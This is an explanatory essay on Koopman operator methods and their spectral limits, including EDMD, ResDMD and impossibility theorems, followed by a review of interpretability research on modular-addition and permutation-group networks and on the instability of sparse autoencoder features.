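Stacked spectral layers are hard to read because the nonlinear functions between them keep creating new frequencies. Koopman models, which describe systems that change over time, put all the nonlinearity into the choice of what to measure. With the right measurements, a single linear operator describes how they change. Its eigenvalues give growth rates and oscillation frequencies, so the "spectral interpretability" that Kiruluta and colleagues credit to these models is plausible.

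### Measurements that evolve linearly

Suppose a system moves from state x to state F(x) in one time step. An observable g is any function of the state, such as the temperature at one place. The Koopman operator K turns g into another observable, which is the value g will have one step later:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

K is linear even if F is not, because the next value of a sum of two measurements is the sum of their next values. But K acts on functions of the state, and these form an infinite-dimensional space even if the state is only two numbers.

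An eigenfunction φ is an observable that K only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue λ, so its value after n steps is λⁿ times its starting value. The eigenvalue may be complex. Its size gives the growth or decay per step, and its angle gives the frequency. In monthly data, for example, an eigenvalue of size 1 with an angle of 30 degrees describes an oscillation that repeats every 12 months without growing or fading.

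Now let g be a list of measurements, such as the temperatures at many places. If we can expand them in eigenfunctions, then

g(xₙ) = Σⱼ λⱼⁿ φⱼ(x₀) vⱼ

Each vⱼ, called a Koopman mode, is a spatial pattern with one number per place, and its eigenvalue describes how that pattern changes over time. Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026) point out in *Koopman operator theory* that the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions are properties of the operator, but the modes depend on what we measure.

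### A nonlinear system that becomes linear

This system changes continuously and has one nonlinear term:

dx₁/dt = a x₁

dx₂/dt = b(x₂ − x₁²)

In continuous time, an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ changes at the rate λφ, so it grows or decays as e^(λt). The trick is to treat x₁² as a third observable. Its rate of change is 2a x₁², so the three observables x₁, x₂ and x₁² form a closed linear system:

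```
        x1         a   0   0       x1
d/dt    x2    =    0   b  -b   ×   x2
        x1²        0   0  2a       x1²
```

The eigenvalues are a, b and 2a. The observables x₁ and x₁² are already eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues a and 2a. To find the one for b, try x₂ − cx₁². Its rate of change is bx₂ − (b + 2ac)x₁², which is b times the original function if b + 2ac = bc. This gives c = b/(b − 2a), so the eigenfunction is

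φ = x₂ − [b/(b − 2a)] x₁²

With a = −0.05 and b = −1, c is 10/9, and φ decays 20 times as fast as x₁. From any starting point, the system therefore moves quickly towards the curve x₂ = (10/9)x₁², then slowly along it to the origin. The eigenfunction gives this curve correctly, whereas someone looking at the equations might have guessed x₂ = x₁², where x₂ momentarily stops changing.

The eigenvalues alone would be less informative. If the system starts at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, then φ starts at −9 and

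x₂(t) = 10e^(−0.1t) − 9e^(−t)

All the eigenvalues are negative, but x₂ rises from 1 to about 7 before it decays, much as the state did in the earlier example with nearly parallel eigenvectors.

### Why modes are not mechanisms

The system has three eigenvalues, −0.05, −0.1 and −1. The eigenvalue −0.1 belongs to x₁², which adds no information beyond x₁, so the three eigenvalues do not indicate three separate processes.

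Mezić and colleagues prove that in every Koopman model, the product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, provided the chosen space of observables contains it. One time step multiplies φ₁ by λ₁ and φ₂ by λ₂, so it multiplies φ₁φ₂ by λ₁λ₂, which is the product's eigenvalue. In continuous time, the eigenvalues add instead. In our example, x₁³ has the eigenvalue −0.15 and x₁φ has −1.05. The list of such products is infinite, but the two eigenfunctions x₁ and φ generate all of it.

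We can't tell from the eigenvalues alone which of them come from products of other eigenfunctions. Decay rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 1 could belong to three unrelated quantities, or the 0.1 could come from squaring the quantity that decays at 0.05. To distinguish the two cases, we have to check whether the eigenfunction for 0.1 is the square of the one for 0.05.

Products can also make an eigenfunction ambiguous. The observable x₁²⁰ has the eigenvalue 20 × (−0.05) = −1, the same as φ, so φ + kx₁²⁰ is an eigenfunction for every number k. Each k gives a different curve for the slow motion. The choice of k hardly matters when x₁ is below 0.5, where x₁²⁰ is less than a millionth. It matters much more at x₁ = 1.5, where x₁²⁰ is more than 3,000. We found a single answer because our three observables didn't include x₁²⁰.

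Even the list of eigenvalues depends on which observables we allow. The square root of |x₁| is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue −0.025, a slower decay rate than any in the original list. More generally, |x₁|ᵖ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue −0.05p for any positive p, so every negative number is an eigenvalue unless we exclude such functions, for example by allowing only polynomials. This can affect calculations. *Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals* (Herwig, Colbrook and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which eigenvalues influenced the numerical results even though their eigenfunctions lay outside the chosen space.

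### Estimating the operator from data

When the equations are unknown, researchers usually estimate the Koopman operator by extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD). They choose a finite dictionary of observables and collect pairs of states one step apart. Let P be a table of the observables' current values, with one row per pair, and Q the table of their next values. EDMD finds the matrix M that minimises ‖PM − Q‖², which is

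M = (PᵀP)⁻¹PᵀQ

for real-valued observables. This is ordinary linear regression, repeated for each observable: it predicts the observable's next value from the current values of the whole dictionary. Each eigenvector of M gives the weights of a combination of observables that should behave like an eigenfunction.

With noise-free measurements of our system taken one time unit apart, and x₁, x₂ and x₁² as the dictionary, EDMD gives the eigenvalues 0.951, 0.905 and 0.368. These match the true values, e^(−0.05), e^(−0.1) and e^(−1), to three decimals.

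### Modes of Arctic sea ice

In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) applied EDMD to monthly satellite maps of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. Many of the eigenvalues were spurious, but they used an error test, described below, to identify 17 reliable ones.

| Eigenvalues | Number | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
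| Exactly 1 | 1 | Average ice cover |
| Size 1, angle a multiple of 30 degrees | 11 | The yearly cycle and its harmonics |
| Size slightly below 1 | 5 | A slow decay, alone or combined with the yearly cycle |

These 17 eigenvalues represent fewer than 17 processes, because some can be derived from others. The 11 seasonal eigenvalues are powers of the yearly oscillation, and multiplying the slow decay by the yearly oscillation gives the other decaying ones. Colbrook and colleagues compared the eigenfunctions of two of the combined modes with the expected products and found correlations of about 0.98.

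The slow decay has a time constant of 233 months, or about 19 years, and its mode is concentrated in the Barents and Kara Seas. A climate scientist can use both the timescale and the region, and the region agrees with earlier observations of where ice is disappearing. But the modes overlap and partly cancel, so a single mode can have values above 100% ice cover and shouldn't be read as a map of observable ice.

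A time constant of 233 months corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 0.9957, only 0.0043 away from that of a pattern that never fades, so an estimate with a larger error bound isn't enough by itself to distinguish slow decay from no decay. When Colbrook and colleagues analysed ten-year periods separately, the errors for the average and seasonal modes were as large as 0.048. They also checked the decaying eigenfunction separately on 1980–1999 and 2000–2019, and they describe its connection to climate change as "likely nuanced".

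Removing spurious modes also improved forecasts. More than a month ahead, their model classified places as ice or open water more accurately than IceNet, a deep network. It had at most 260,100 parameters, compared with IceNet's 44 million. But the dictionaries used for forecasting were different from the one used to map the modes, so the accuracy of the forecasts doesn't directly confirm the interpretation of those modes.

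### Dictionaries that leave something out

The worked example succeeded because its dictionary was closed, meaning that each observable's next value is a linear combination of the observables in the dictionary. If we leave out x₁², EDMD must approximate it using x₁ and x₂. Suppose the data have x₁ spread evenly between 0 and 2, and x₂ independent of it with mean zero. The best approximation of x₁² is then 1.5x₁. EDMD finds the correct eigenvalues 0.951 and 0.368 but misses 0.905. The model therefore predicts that x₂ will eventually halve every 14 time units, when it actually halves every 7.

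If x₁ is instead spread evenly between −2 and 2, the best approximation of x₁² is zero, and the model shows no effect of x₁ on x₂. The change in sampled range alone causes this difference, since the system and the dictionary are the same in both cases.

For many systems, adding more observables never closes the dictionary. If dx/dt = x − x³, the rate of change of x involves x³, the rate of change of x³ involves x⁵, and so on. Researchers commonly assume that some finite, informative set of observables is closed, but this may be false (Colbrook and Townsend, 2021, *Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems*).

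EDMD can then produce eigenvalues unrelated to the true operator, which is called spectral pollution, and can also miss the true spectrum. An extreme example shows both problems. An endless row of fair coins, with heads counted as +1 and tails as −1, moves one place to the left at each step. If gₖ is the value of the coin at position k, the next value of g₄ is the current value of g₅, so Kg₄ = g₅. The system is deterministic, but someone who sees only positions 1 to 4 can't predict the next value at position 4.

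With unlimited data and the dictionary g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄, EDMD correctly predicts the next values of the first three observables. Its best prediction for g₄ is the average, zero. The resulting matrix has 0 as its only eigenvalue, which would mean that some measurement vanishes after one step. But moving the row doesn't change its statistics, so the typical size of a measurement never changes. The true spectrum consists of all complex numbers of absolute value 1. EDMD has therefore found one false eigenvalue and missed the whole spectrum, and it would do the same with a dictionary of a million coins.

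Similar problems occur in less artificial systems. Colbrook and colleagues tested EDMD on the Duffing oscillator, in which a particle moves between two valleys, and found many spurious eigenvalues that persisted as the dictionary grew. They found the same with a heart recording, sea-level data and two standard chaotic systems. Of the six systems they compared in this way, EDMD converged only for a periodic flow past a cylinder.

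### The residual test

Colbrook and Townsend introduced residual dynamic mode decomposition (ResDMD) to detect false eigenvalues. It takes a proposed eigenvalue λ and eigenfunction g and measures how badly they fail the definition. For data pairs (xₘ, yₘ), where yₘ is the state one step after xₘ, the residual is

res² = Σₘ |g(yₘ) − λg(xₘ)|² / Σₘ |g(xₘ)|²

EDMD fits the next values using only functions in the dictionary, so its matrix omits anything the dictionary can't express. The residual includes that missing part because it compares λg with the actual next values of g. Computing the residual requires QᵀQ in addition to the PᵀP and PᵀQ that EDMD uses, and all three come from the same data.

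In the coin example, EDMD returns the eigenvalue 0 with g₄ as its eigenfunction. The next value of g₄ is g₅, which is always +1 or −1, so the residual is 1, as large as the observable itself. ResDMD therefore rejects the eigenvalue.

A small residual ε means that g changes approximately as λⁿ for a while. If no observable grows in average size and |λ| is at most 1, the error after n steps is at most nε. With monthly steps and a residual of 0.01, for example, the error after a year is at most 12% of the observable's size. If the operator is normal, the true spectrum also contains a number within ε of λ, but if it is non-normal, the nearest point in the spectrum can be much further away.

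The test has several limitations. According to Herwig and colleagues, when there are no more data points than dictionary functions, every eigenpair that EDMD finds has a residual of zero, because the regression can fit the data perfectly. Even with more data, the residual is only an estimate, because the formula uses a finite sample. Filtering by residual also can't recover eigenpairs that EDMD missed. In the example without x₁², ResDMD can confirm the eigenvalue 0.951 but can't find 0.905, because the dictionary doesn't contain its eigenfunction.

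A small residual also doesn't prove that the system has an oscillation at that particular frequency. Take any λ of size 1 and combine N coins as

g = λ⁻¹g₁ + λ⁻²g₂ + … + λ⁻ᴺg_N

Moving the row changes this sum almost exactly as multiplying it by λ would. Only the terms at the two ends differ, which leaves a residual of √(2/N), or 0.1 for 200 coins and 0.01 for 20,000. The same is true at every frequency, so a researcher who tested only a 12-step cycle would find a small residual even in a row of random coins. ResDMD would correctly identify this λ as part of the spectrum, even though the coins have no 12-step cycle.

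### Chaotic systems

The coins have a continuous spectrum. Apart from constants, no observable is an exact eigenfunction, so there are no modes to list. The same is true of the Lorenz system, a simplified convection model and standard example of chaos. Colbrook and colleagues note that its Koopman operator, on the set of states where the system settles, has no eigenvalue except 1. Constant observables have that eigenvalue in every system, so they give no information about this one.

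EDMD always produces apparent modes for a chaotic system, because any finite matrix has eigenvalues. Some of these modes may be useful for short forecasts, but there is no fixed set of true modes for them to approach as the dictionary grows.

Many real systems are partly regular and partly chaotic. Colbrook and colleagues simulated fluid in a square box with a moving lid and measured how much of the variation in the fluid's kinetic energy came from true eigenfunctions.

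| Reynolds number | Behaviour | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | Steady | No oscillation |
| 10,000 to 15,000 | Repeats regularly | One frequency and its multiples |
| 15,000 to about 18,000 | Combines several regular rhythms | Several frequencies and their combinations |
| About 18,000 to 22,000 | Partly chaotic | Eigenvalues and a growing continuous part |
| Above 22,000 | Fully chaotic | Only a continuous part |

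At low Reynolds numbers, an engineer can read the frequency of each oscillation from the Koopman spectrum. The spectrum is still informative at high Reynolds numbers, mainly because it shows that the flow has no discrete set of frequencies to list.

### Systems with several resting states

Another problem arises when a system can settle in more than one place. In many applications, the goal is a linear embedding, a finite list of observables that evolves linearly. Ideally the embedding is continuous and one-to-one, so that its values change without jumps as the state changes and determine the state.

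Researchers had suspected that such embeddings can't exist for systems with several separate equilibria. Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, worked out when this is true. A limit set contains the states that a trajectory keeps returning to, or approaches ever more closely, as time goes on. It can be an equilibrium, a cycle or a chaotic attractor. Their theorem applies to a connected region that no trajectory leaves, under two conditions:

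- Every trajectory stays inside a compact part of the region, so it neither runs off to infinity nor approaches a point missing from the region.
- The region contains more than one limit set, but no more than countably many.

Any continuous linear embedding must then give all the limit sets the same image, so it can't be one-to-one.

If a continuous map turns dx/dt = x − x³ into a linear system whose trajectories stay bounded, it must send the equilibria −1, 0 and 1 to the same point. Any positive starting point leads to 1, however close it is to 0. Because the map is continuous, it places a starting point near 0 close to the image of 0. In the linear system, the distance between two trajectories never exceeds a fixed multiple of their initial distance. We can make this bound as small as we like by starting closer to 0, so the images of 0 and 1 must be identical. The same argument with negative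 starting points applies to −1.

A model of only part of the system can avoid this. For positive x, the observable x⁻² − 1 is one-to-one and decays with eigenvalue −2. But it becomes infinite at 0, and if we also use it for negative x, it has the same value at −1 as at 1.

The theorem covers the Duffing oscillator with friction and the Lorenz system, but it does not apply to every system with more than one equilibrium. Liu and colleagues cite a system with two equilibria and some unbounded trajectories that has a smooth, one-to-one linear embedding.

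Discontinuous observables can also avoid this problem. In the system above, the sign of x never changes, so it is an eigenfunction, and it shows which equilibrium the system will reach. But it jumps at 0. Berger and Jungers (2026), in *Data-driven Koopman mode approximation*, note that systems with two stable states have such discontinuous eigenfunctions, which polynomials approximate well only if their degree is high. A smooth dictionary may therefore be least accurate at the boundary between the two outcomes, where a reader most needs an explanation.

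### What no algorithm can guarantee

ResDMD and larger dictionaries solve some of these problems, but Colbrook and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve them all without extra information about the system.

Suppose an algorithm can measure where a system goes from any number of states, to any accuracy. Even then, it may be impossible to construct a sequence of such algorithms that converges to the approximate point spectrum, the set of every λ for which there are observables with arbitrarily small residuals. No sequence converges for every system in either of two classes. The first class is continuous, invertible, area-preserving maps of a disk, and the second is smooth, invertible maps of an interval with fixed bounds on their derivatives. For any randomised algorithm, each class also contains a system on which the probability of success is at most 50%.

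The proof constructs an adversarial system. At any stage, the algorithm has examined only finitely many states. Colbrook and colleagues change the map between those states in a way that keeps all the measurements correct but makes the spectrum very different. They wait until the algorithm has enough data to adjust its answer, then make another change in a smaller region. The modified maps converge to a single system on which the algorithm switches between two answers forever.

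Every algorithm fails on some system, but a researcher may still be able to design an algorithm that works for a particular known system. The 50% limit is a worst-case result, like the hardness results for explaining neural networks, so it doesn't mean that Koopman methods fail on half of real systems. Colbrook and colleagues argue that the failures are not rare curiosities, because they occur in widely studied classes of system, but the theorem doesn't measure how often they occur in practice.

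The researchers also identify two kinds of information that make the problem solvable. One is knowing that the system preserves a measure, such as volume, as frictionless systems do. The other is knowing a modulus of continuity, a bound on how far apart two nearby states can be after one step.

| What we know about a continuous system | Successive limits that are enough to find the spectrum |
|---|---|
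| It preserves a measure and has a known modulus of continuity | 1, with error bounds |
| It has a known modulus of continuity | 2 |
| It preserves a measure | 2 |
| Nothing more | 3 |

When two limits are needed, we must, for example, first let the amount of data go to infinity for a fixed dictionary, and only then enlarge the dictionary. There is no general rule for how much data each dictionary needs. When three limits are needed, the last one reduces the tolerance for the residual. Data are finite in practice, so someone who can't justify the assumptions in the first row can't be sure that the computed spectrum is close to the true one.

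Finding exact eigenvalues is harder still. Even for smooth, invertible, measure-preserving systems with bounds on their derivatives, no single-limit algorithm can always determine whether there is an eigenvalue other than 1. The coins illustrate this problem, since finite data can make a continuous spectrum look like a collection of oscillations.

The results depend on the choice of observables. Boullé, Colbrook and Conradie (2025), in *Convergent Methods for Koopman Operators on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, use function spaces defined by a kernel, where a function's value at any point depends continuously on the function. This removes the need for a separate large-data limit. Impossibility results still apply, including a limit of two thirds on the success probability of randomised algorithms. The spectrum also belongs to the operator on the new space, so it may not be the one the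 researcher wanted.

### Observables learned by neural networks

Choosing a dictionary by hand is difficult, so many researchers train a neural network to do it. In *Learning Deep Neural Network Representations for Koopman Operators of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Yeung, Kundu and Hodas (2017) jointly trained a deep network that produces the observables and a matrix that predicts their next values. On simulated linear systems with some hidden variables, their method had errors below 1% on new data, compared with 12% to 16% for EDMD with a polynomial dictionary.

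The matrix in such a model still has eigenvalues, and they are more stable than most numbers in a neural network. If we mix the network's outputs, as we can mix the channels of a Fourier neural operator, and adjust the rest of the model to compensate, the individual weights change but the eigenvalues stay the same.

But an eigenvalue only describes how quickly something grows, fades or oscillates. The eigenfunction describes what that something is, and it is now a weighted sum of a deep network's outputs. In the worked example, the eigenfunction x₂ − (10/9)x₁² was short enough to read and plot. An encoder, the network that turns the state into observables, has no formula that short. Yeung and colleagues varied one input at a time and plotted the responses. They saw spikes, dips and ramps, which describe the shape of the observables but not what they mean.

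An eigenfunction can be hard to read even with a fixed dictionary. In the sea ice study, each observable measured how similar the latest six months of maps were to six months from the past. Each eigenfunction was a weighted sum of hundreds of these similarities, much like a kernel model. Colbrook and colleagues interpreted each eigenfunction from its mode and its values over time, and the same approach could work for a learned encoder.

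Training can lead the encoder to set every observable to zero, which makes the next values perfectly predictable but the model useless. Berger and Jungers call this the collapse problem. A common remedy is to add a decoder, a second neural network that must reconstruct the state from the observables. The full model then has a linear step between two deep networks, and a person must also understand the decoder to know how changing one observable would affect the predicted state. Berger and Jungers propose a training method that avoids collapse without a decoder, but they caution that spectral pollution can affect any method that projects the operator onto a finite set of observables.

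The theorem about multiple limit sets also applies to learned encoders. Liu and colleagues show that, under the same conditions, any given continuous embedding that distinguishes two limit sets cannot fit the data exactly once the samples are numerous enough and close enough in time. Real networks rarely fit exactly, so a trained model may still separate two equilibria, but its linear predictions will then have some error.

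*ResKoopNet* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) addresses some of these weaknesses by training the encoder to minimise the residuals directly, so the method can search for better eigenfunctions as well as reject bad ones. On a frictionless pendulum, it recovered the spectrum with far fewer observables than ResDMD needed. This strengthens the evidence that the eigenvalues are genuine, but it doesn't make the learned observables easier to understand.

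Su, Shu and colleagues (2026) argue in *KoopGen* that a fixed finite matrix is unsuitable for systems with a continuous spectrum. Their model lets the matrix change with the state, and it forecast several chaotic systems more accurately than two earlier Koopman networks. It also separates each matrix into a part that conserves energy and a part that adds or removes it, which is useful to a physicist. But a model whose matrix depends on the state is not linear and has no single list of eigenvalues. For example, we can write dx/dt = x − x³ as growth at the rate 1 − x², but this doesn't give us a linear description of the system.

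One eigenfunction learned for a pendulum was readable. Its magnitude followed the pendulum's energy, and its angle followed the position within the swing. A pendulum's state has only two numbers, so the researchers could plot the whole function and compare it with a known quantity. This isn't possible for the sea ice maps, because they have 97,877 points each and no one can plot a function of that many variables.

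## How much can be read from the weights of a deep network?

The eigenvalues of a learned Koopman model are fairly stable, but the individual weights of a deep network are not, because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. Most researchers have therefore stopped trying to read weights one at a time, but they have learned a good deal about some networks in other ways.

### Why a single weight means little

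Here is a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

y = 2 max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 3 max(0, x₂)

Listing the hidden units in the other order rearranges the weights but doesn't change the output. We can also rescale the first unit by a factor of 10, just as we could rescale the channels of a Fourier neural operator:

y = 0.2 max(0, 10x₁ − 10x₂) + 3 max(0, x₂)

This is the same function, so the weight from x₁ to the first unit could be any positive number. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that reordering the units leaves the network's function unchanged in any MLP that applies its nonlinearity to each unit separately. Rescaling also leaves it unchanged when the nonlinearity replaces negative values with zero. A layer of 512 units has more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ possible orderings.

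We can handle these symmetries by choosing a standard order and scale. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a family of networks whose function determines the weights, apart from a change of basis at each neuron. If the weights are also orthonormal, a reader can recover the multiplication rule of the underlying mathematical structure from them.

A more serious problem is that one hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have units by spreading each feature over many units. A weight attached to one of those units then contributes to many computations.

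Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activation that represent something recognisable, and for circuits, which are small groups of connected parts that carry out a task. They test their conclusions with interventions such as ablation, in which they set part of a network to zero or to its average value and measure what changes.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the best example of a spectral reading in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches 113 or more. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised these quickly, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to answer the other pairs correctly.

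The researchers found that the network places each number on a circle and adds angles. For a frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by the cosine and sine of this angle, does the same for b, and combines them with two standard identities:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

It then gives each possible answer c a score of

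cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

Take 60 + 70, which is 130, or 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the angle for 60 is 156.1 degrees after removing whole turns, and the angle for 70 is 242.1 degrees. Their cosines are −0.914 and −0.468, and their sines are 0.405 and −0.884. The identities give

cos w(a + b) = 0.427 + 0.358 = 0.786

sin w(a + b) = −0.189 + 0.808 = 0.619

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, which is also the angle for 17, so the answer 17 gets the highest possible score, 1. But 25 gets 0.998, because the eight steps from 17 to 25 make almost exactly a whole number of turns at this frequency. The network avoids this near-tie by using five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4.

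Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies by taking Fourier transforms of the weights and activations across the 113 numbers. A single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 hidden neurons. The scores in the formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. They then changed the network to test whether these patterns produced its answers. The table shows its loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. The loss would be 4.73 if the network gave all 113 answers the same probability.

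| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas that use one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of the output at the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer for the five cosines and sines | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing everything outside the five frequencies made the network slightly better, and removing the ten directions made it worse than guessing. The part of the network that uses the five frequencies developed gradually during training, well before accuracy on new pairs suddenly rose.

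The Fourier basis works so well here because the task has a shift symmetry. Adding 1 to either input always moves the correct answer up by 1. The same kind of symmetry makes sinusoids the natural basis for filters. The task does not determine which frequencies a network will use, though. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the number of frequencies depends on the architecture and that different training settings can produce different circuits.

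### Representations or cosets?

Networks that combine permutations are a harder case. The 120 ways to rearrange five books on a shelf form a group called S₅. The network receives two of these rearrangements and must output the result of doing one after the other.

The Fourier basis for this task consists of irreducible representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for doing one rearrangement after the other. It is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. For addition modulo 113, every irreducible representation except the constant one is a rotation at a single frequency. Those of S₅ include the sign representation, which is +1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number, and the standard representation, which consists of 4 × 4 matrices.

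In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that networks look up the matrices for the two inputs, multiply them, and compare the product with each possible answer. The comparison uses a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest for the correct answer. In their main network, the sign and standard representations accounted for almost all the variation in the input weights and 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard matrix of the product raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55.

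Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. In their account, a typical neuron checks whether the combined rearrangement moves a book from one particular place to another, such as from place 5 to place 1. It adds two numbers from this table:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
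|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the first rearrangement sends the book in place 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Which place the second rearrangement empties into place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the first rearrangement sends the book to place 2 and the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 1, the numbers are −2 and 2, which cancel. They cancel only when the two places match, which is exactly when the combined rearrangement moves the book from place 5 to place 1. Of the 120 rearrangements, 24 do this. They form a coset, the set we get by combining one fixed rearrangement with every member of a subgroup. The subgroup here is the rearrangements that leave a particular book in place. The neuron also outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs other neurons with the signs reversed. Together, the 25 possible pairs of places identify the rearrangement.

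Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on permutations of six objects. In the vast majority of neurons, the contribution from each input was almost constant within the cosets of some subgroup. They also tested three predictions of their account. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution should stop the numbers from cancelling, and it reduced accuracy to 0%. Reversing both signs should make no difference, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing the nonlinear function, which discards negative sums, with an absolute value should help, and the loss fell from two millionths to less than a trillionth.

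They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the one-dimensional sign representation, and argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence also fits the coset account. A calculation shows why. Suppose each possible answer is scored by the number of books it sends to the same place as the correct answer does. This score equals the number of cosets of the kind above that contain both rearrangements, and it is exactly one more than the trace that the matrix account uses with the standard representation. For example, the correct answer has five matches and a trace of 4, and an answer that differs by one swap has three matches and a trace of 2. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change the ranking, so we can't tell from the outputs which method a network uses.

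### Testing the two accounts with proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. A neuron's weight for the rearrangement g has the form

aᵀρ(g)b

where ρ(g) is the representation's matrix and a and b are fixed vectors. As g varies, ρ(g) moves b around a small set of vectors. In the simplest case for the standard representation, there are five, evenly spaced in four dimensions. All the rearrangements that send b to the same vector form a coset, so a weight built from a representation is also constant on cosets. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) describes the general relationship in similar terms: a vector moved by a representation distinguishes only cosets, while the full matrix can distinguish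 more.

Wu and colleagues turned the explanations into programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The guarantee has to be valid even if the explanation is wrong, so a poor explanation leads to a low guarantee. On 100 networks trained on S₅, the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and averaged 50.4% across all 100. Computing its guarantee took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either, because it doesn't explain how the hidden layer multiplies.

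A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, since the program's assumptions may be too pessimistic. But many of the networks on which Wu and colleagues' own account failed differed from it in specific ways, such as missing some of the necessary neurons. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe, and got results in the same direction. Passing those interventions was therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have been strong evidence against it.

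The dispute shows that a close fit in a chosen basis establishes little about the algorithm. Irreducible representations provide a complete basis, so any set of weights can be expanded in it, and weights that are constant on certain cosets need only a few terms. Chughtai and colleagues' percentages were evidence about where the weights lie in that basis, but the claim that the network multiplies matrices needed separate evidence.

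Later work strengthened their account of the basis. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, with weights of the form aᵀρ(g)b. The proof covers two-layer networks that square their hidden values and train on every pair of group elements.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, used the task alone to predict, before training, where the input weights of S₅ networks would end up. The theory allowed two subspaces, each with 16 of the 120 dimensions. In ordinary training, a median of 90.5% of the weights' squared size ended up in one of them. Networks restricted to such a subspace from the start learned the general rule in a median of 150 steps instead of 64,050. This is better evidence than a fit found afterwards,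 because the prediction could have failed. The result still doesn't show how the neurons combine the information in the subspace.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Nobody knows of a group that would supply a basis for a language model, so researchers learn a dictionary from the model's activations instead. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector h using a few features:

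z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Training adjusts E, D, b and c so that ĥ is close to h while most entries of z are zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and the corresponding entry of z gives that feature's strength. There are usually many more features than dimensions in h, so the columns of D are not a basis.

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting weights and matched up their features. They counted a feature as shared if the corresponding directions in both E and D had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. Two with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. A feature can be legible without being identifiable, since some unshared features had convincing explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US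 Supreme Court cases.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so their results don't show that SAEs became more reliable between 2025 and 2026. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of SAE. In the table, a stable feature reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and an unstable one in at most 5%. The first column of numbers gives the share of activation variance that each SAE reproduces.

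| Type of SAE | Variance reproduced | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of the feature strengths | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Only the 64 strongest features kept (TopK) | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most repeatable type of SAE reproduced the activations least accurately. More training helped TopK SAEs only up to a point, and about 8% of their features were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens.

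The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. Even when the researchers removed four times as many of them, the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions suffered little damage. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same subspace in every run, as happens with singular vectors that share a singular value. In an artificial dataset where 20 of the true features lay in a two-dimensional subspace, those features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the others almost always did.

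Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically generated explanations of the features could still score well, but few of the features were stable when the SAE training was repeated, a problem that was not apparent from the explanation scores.

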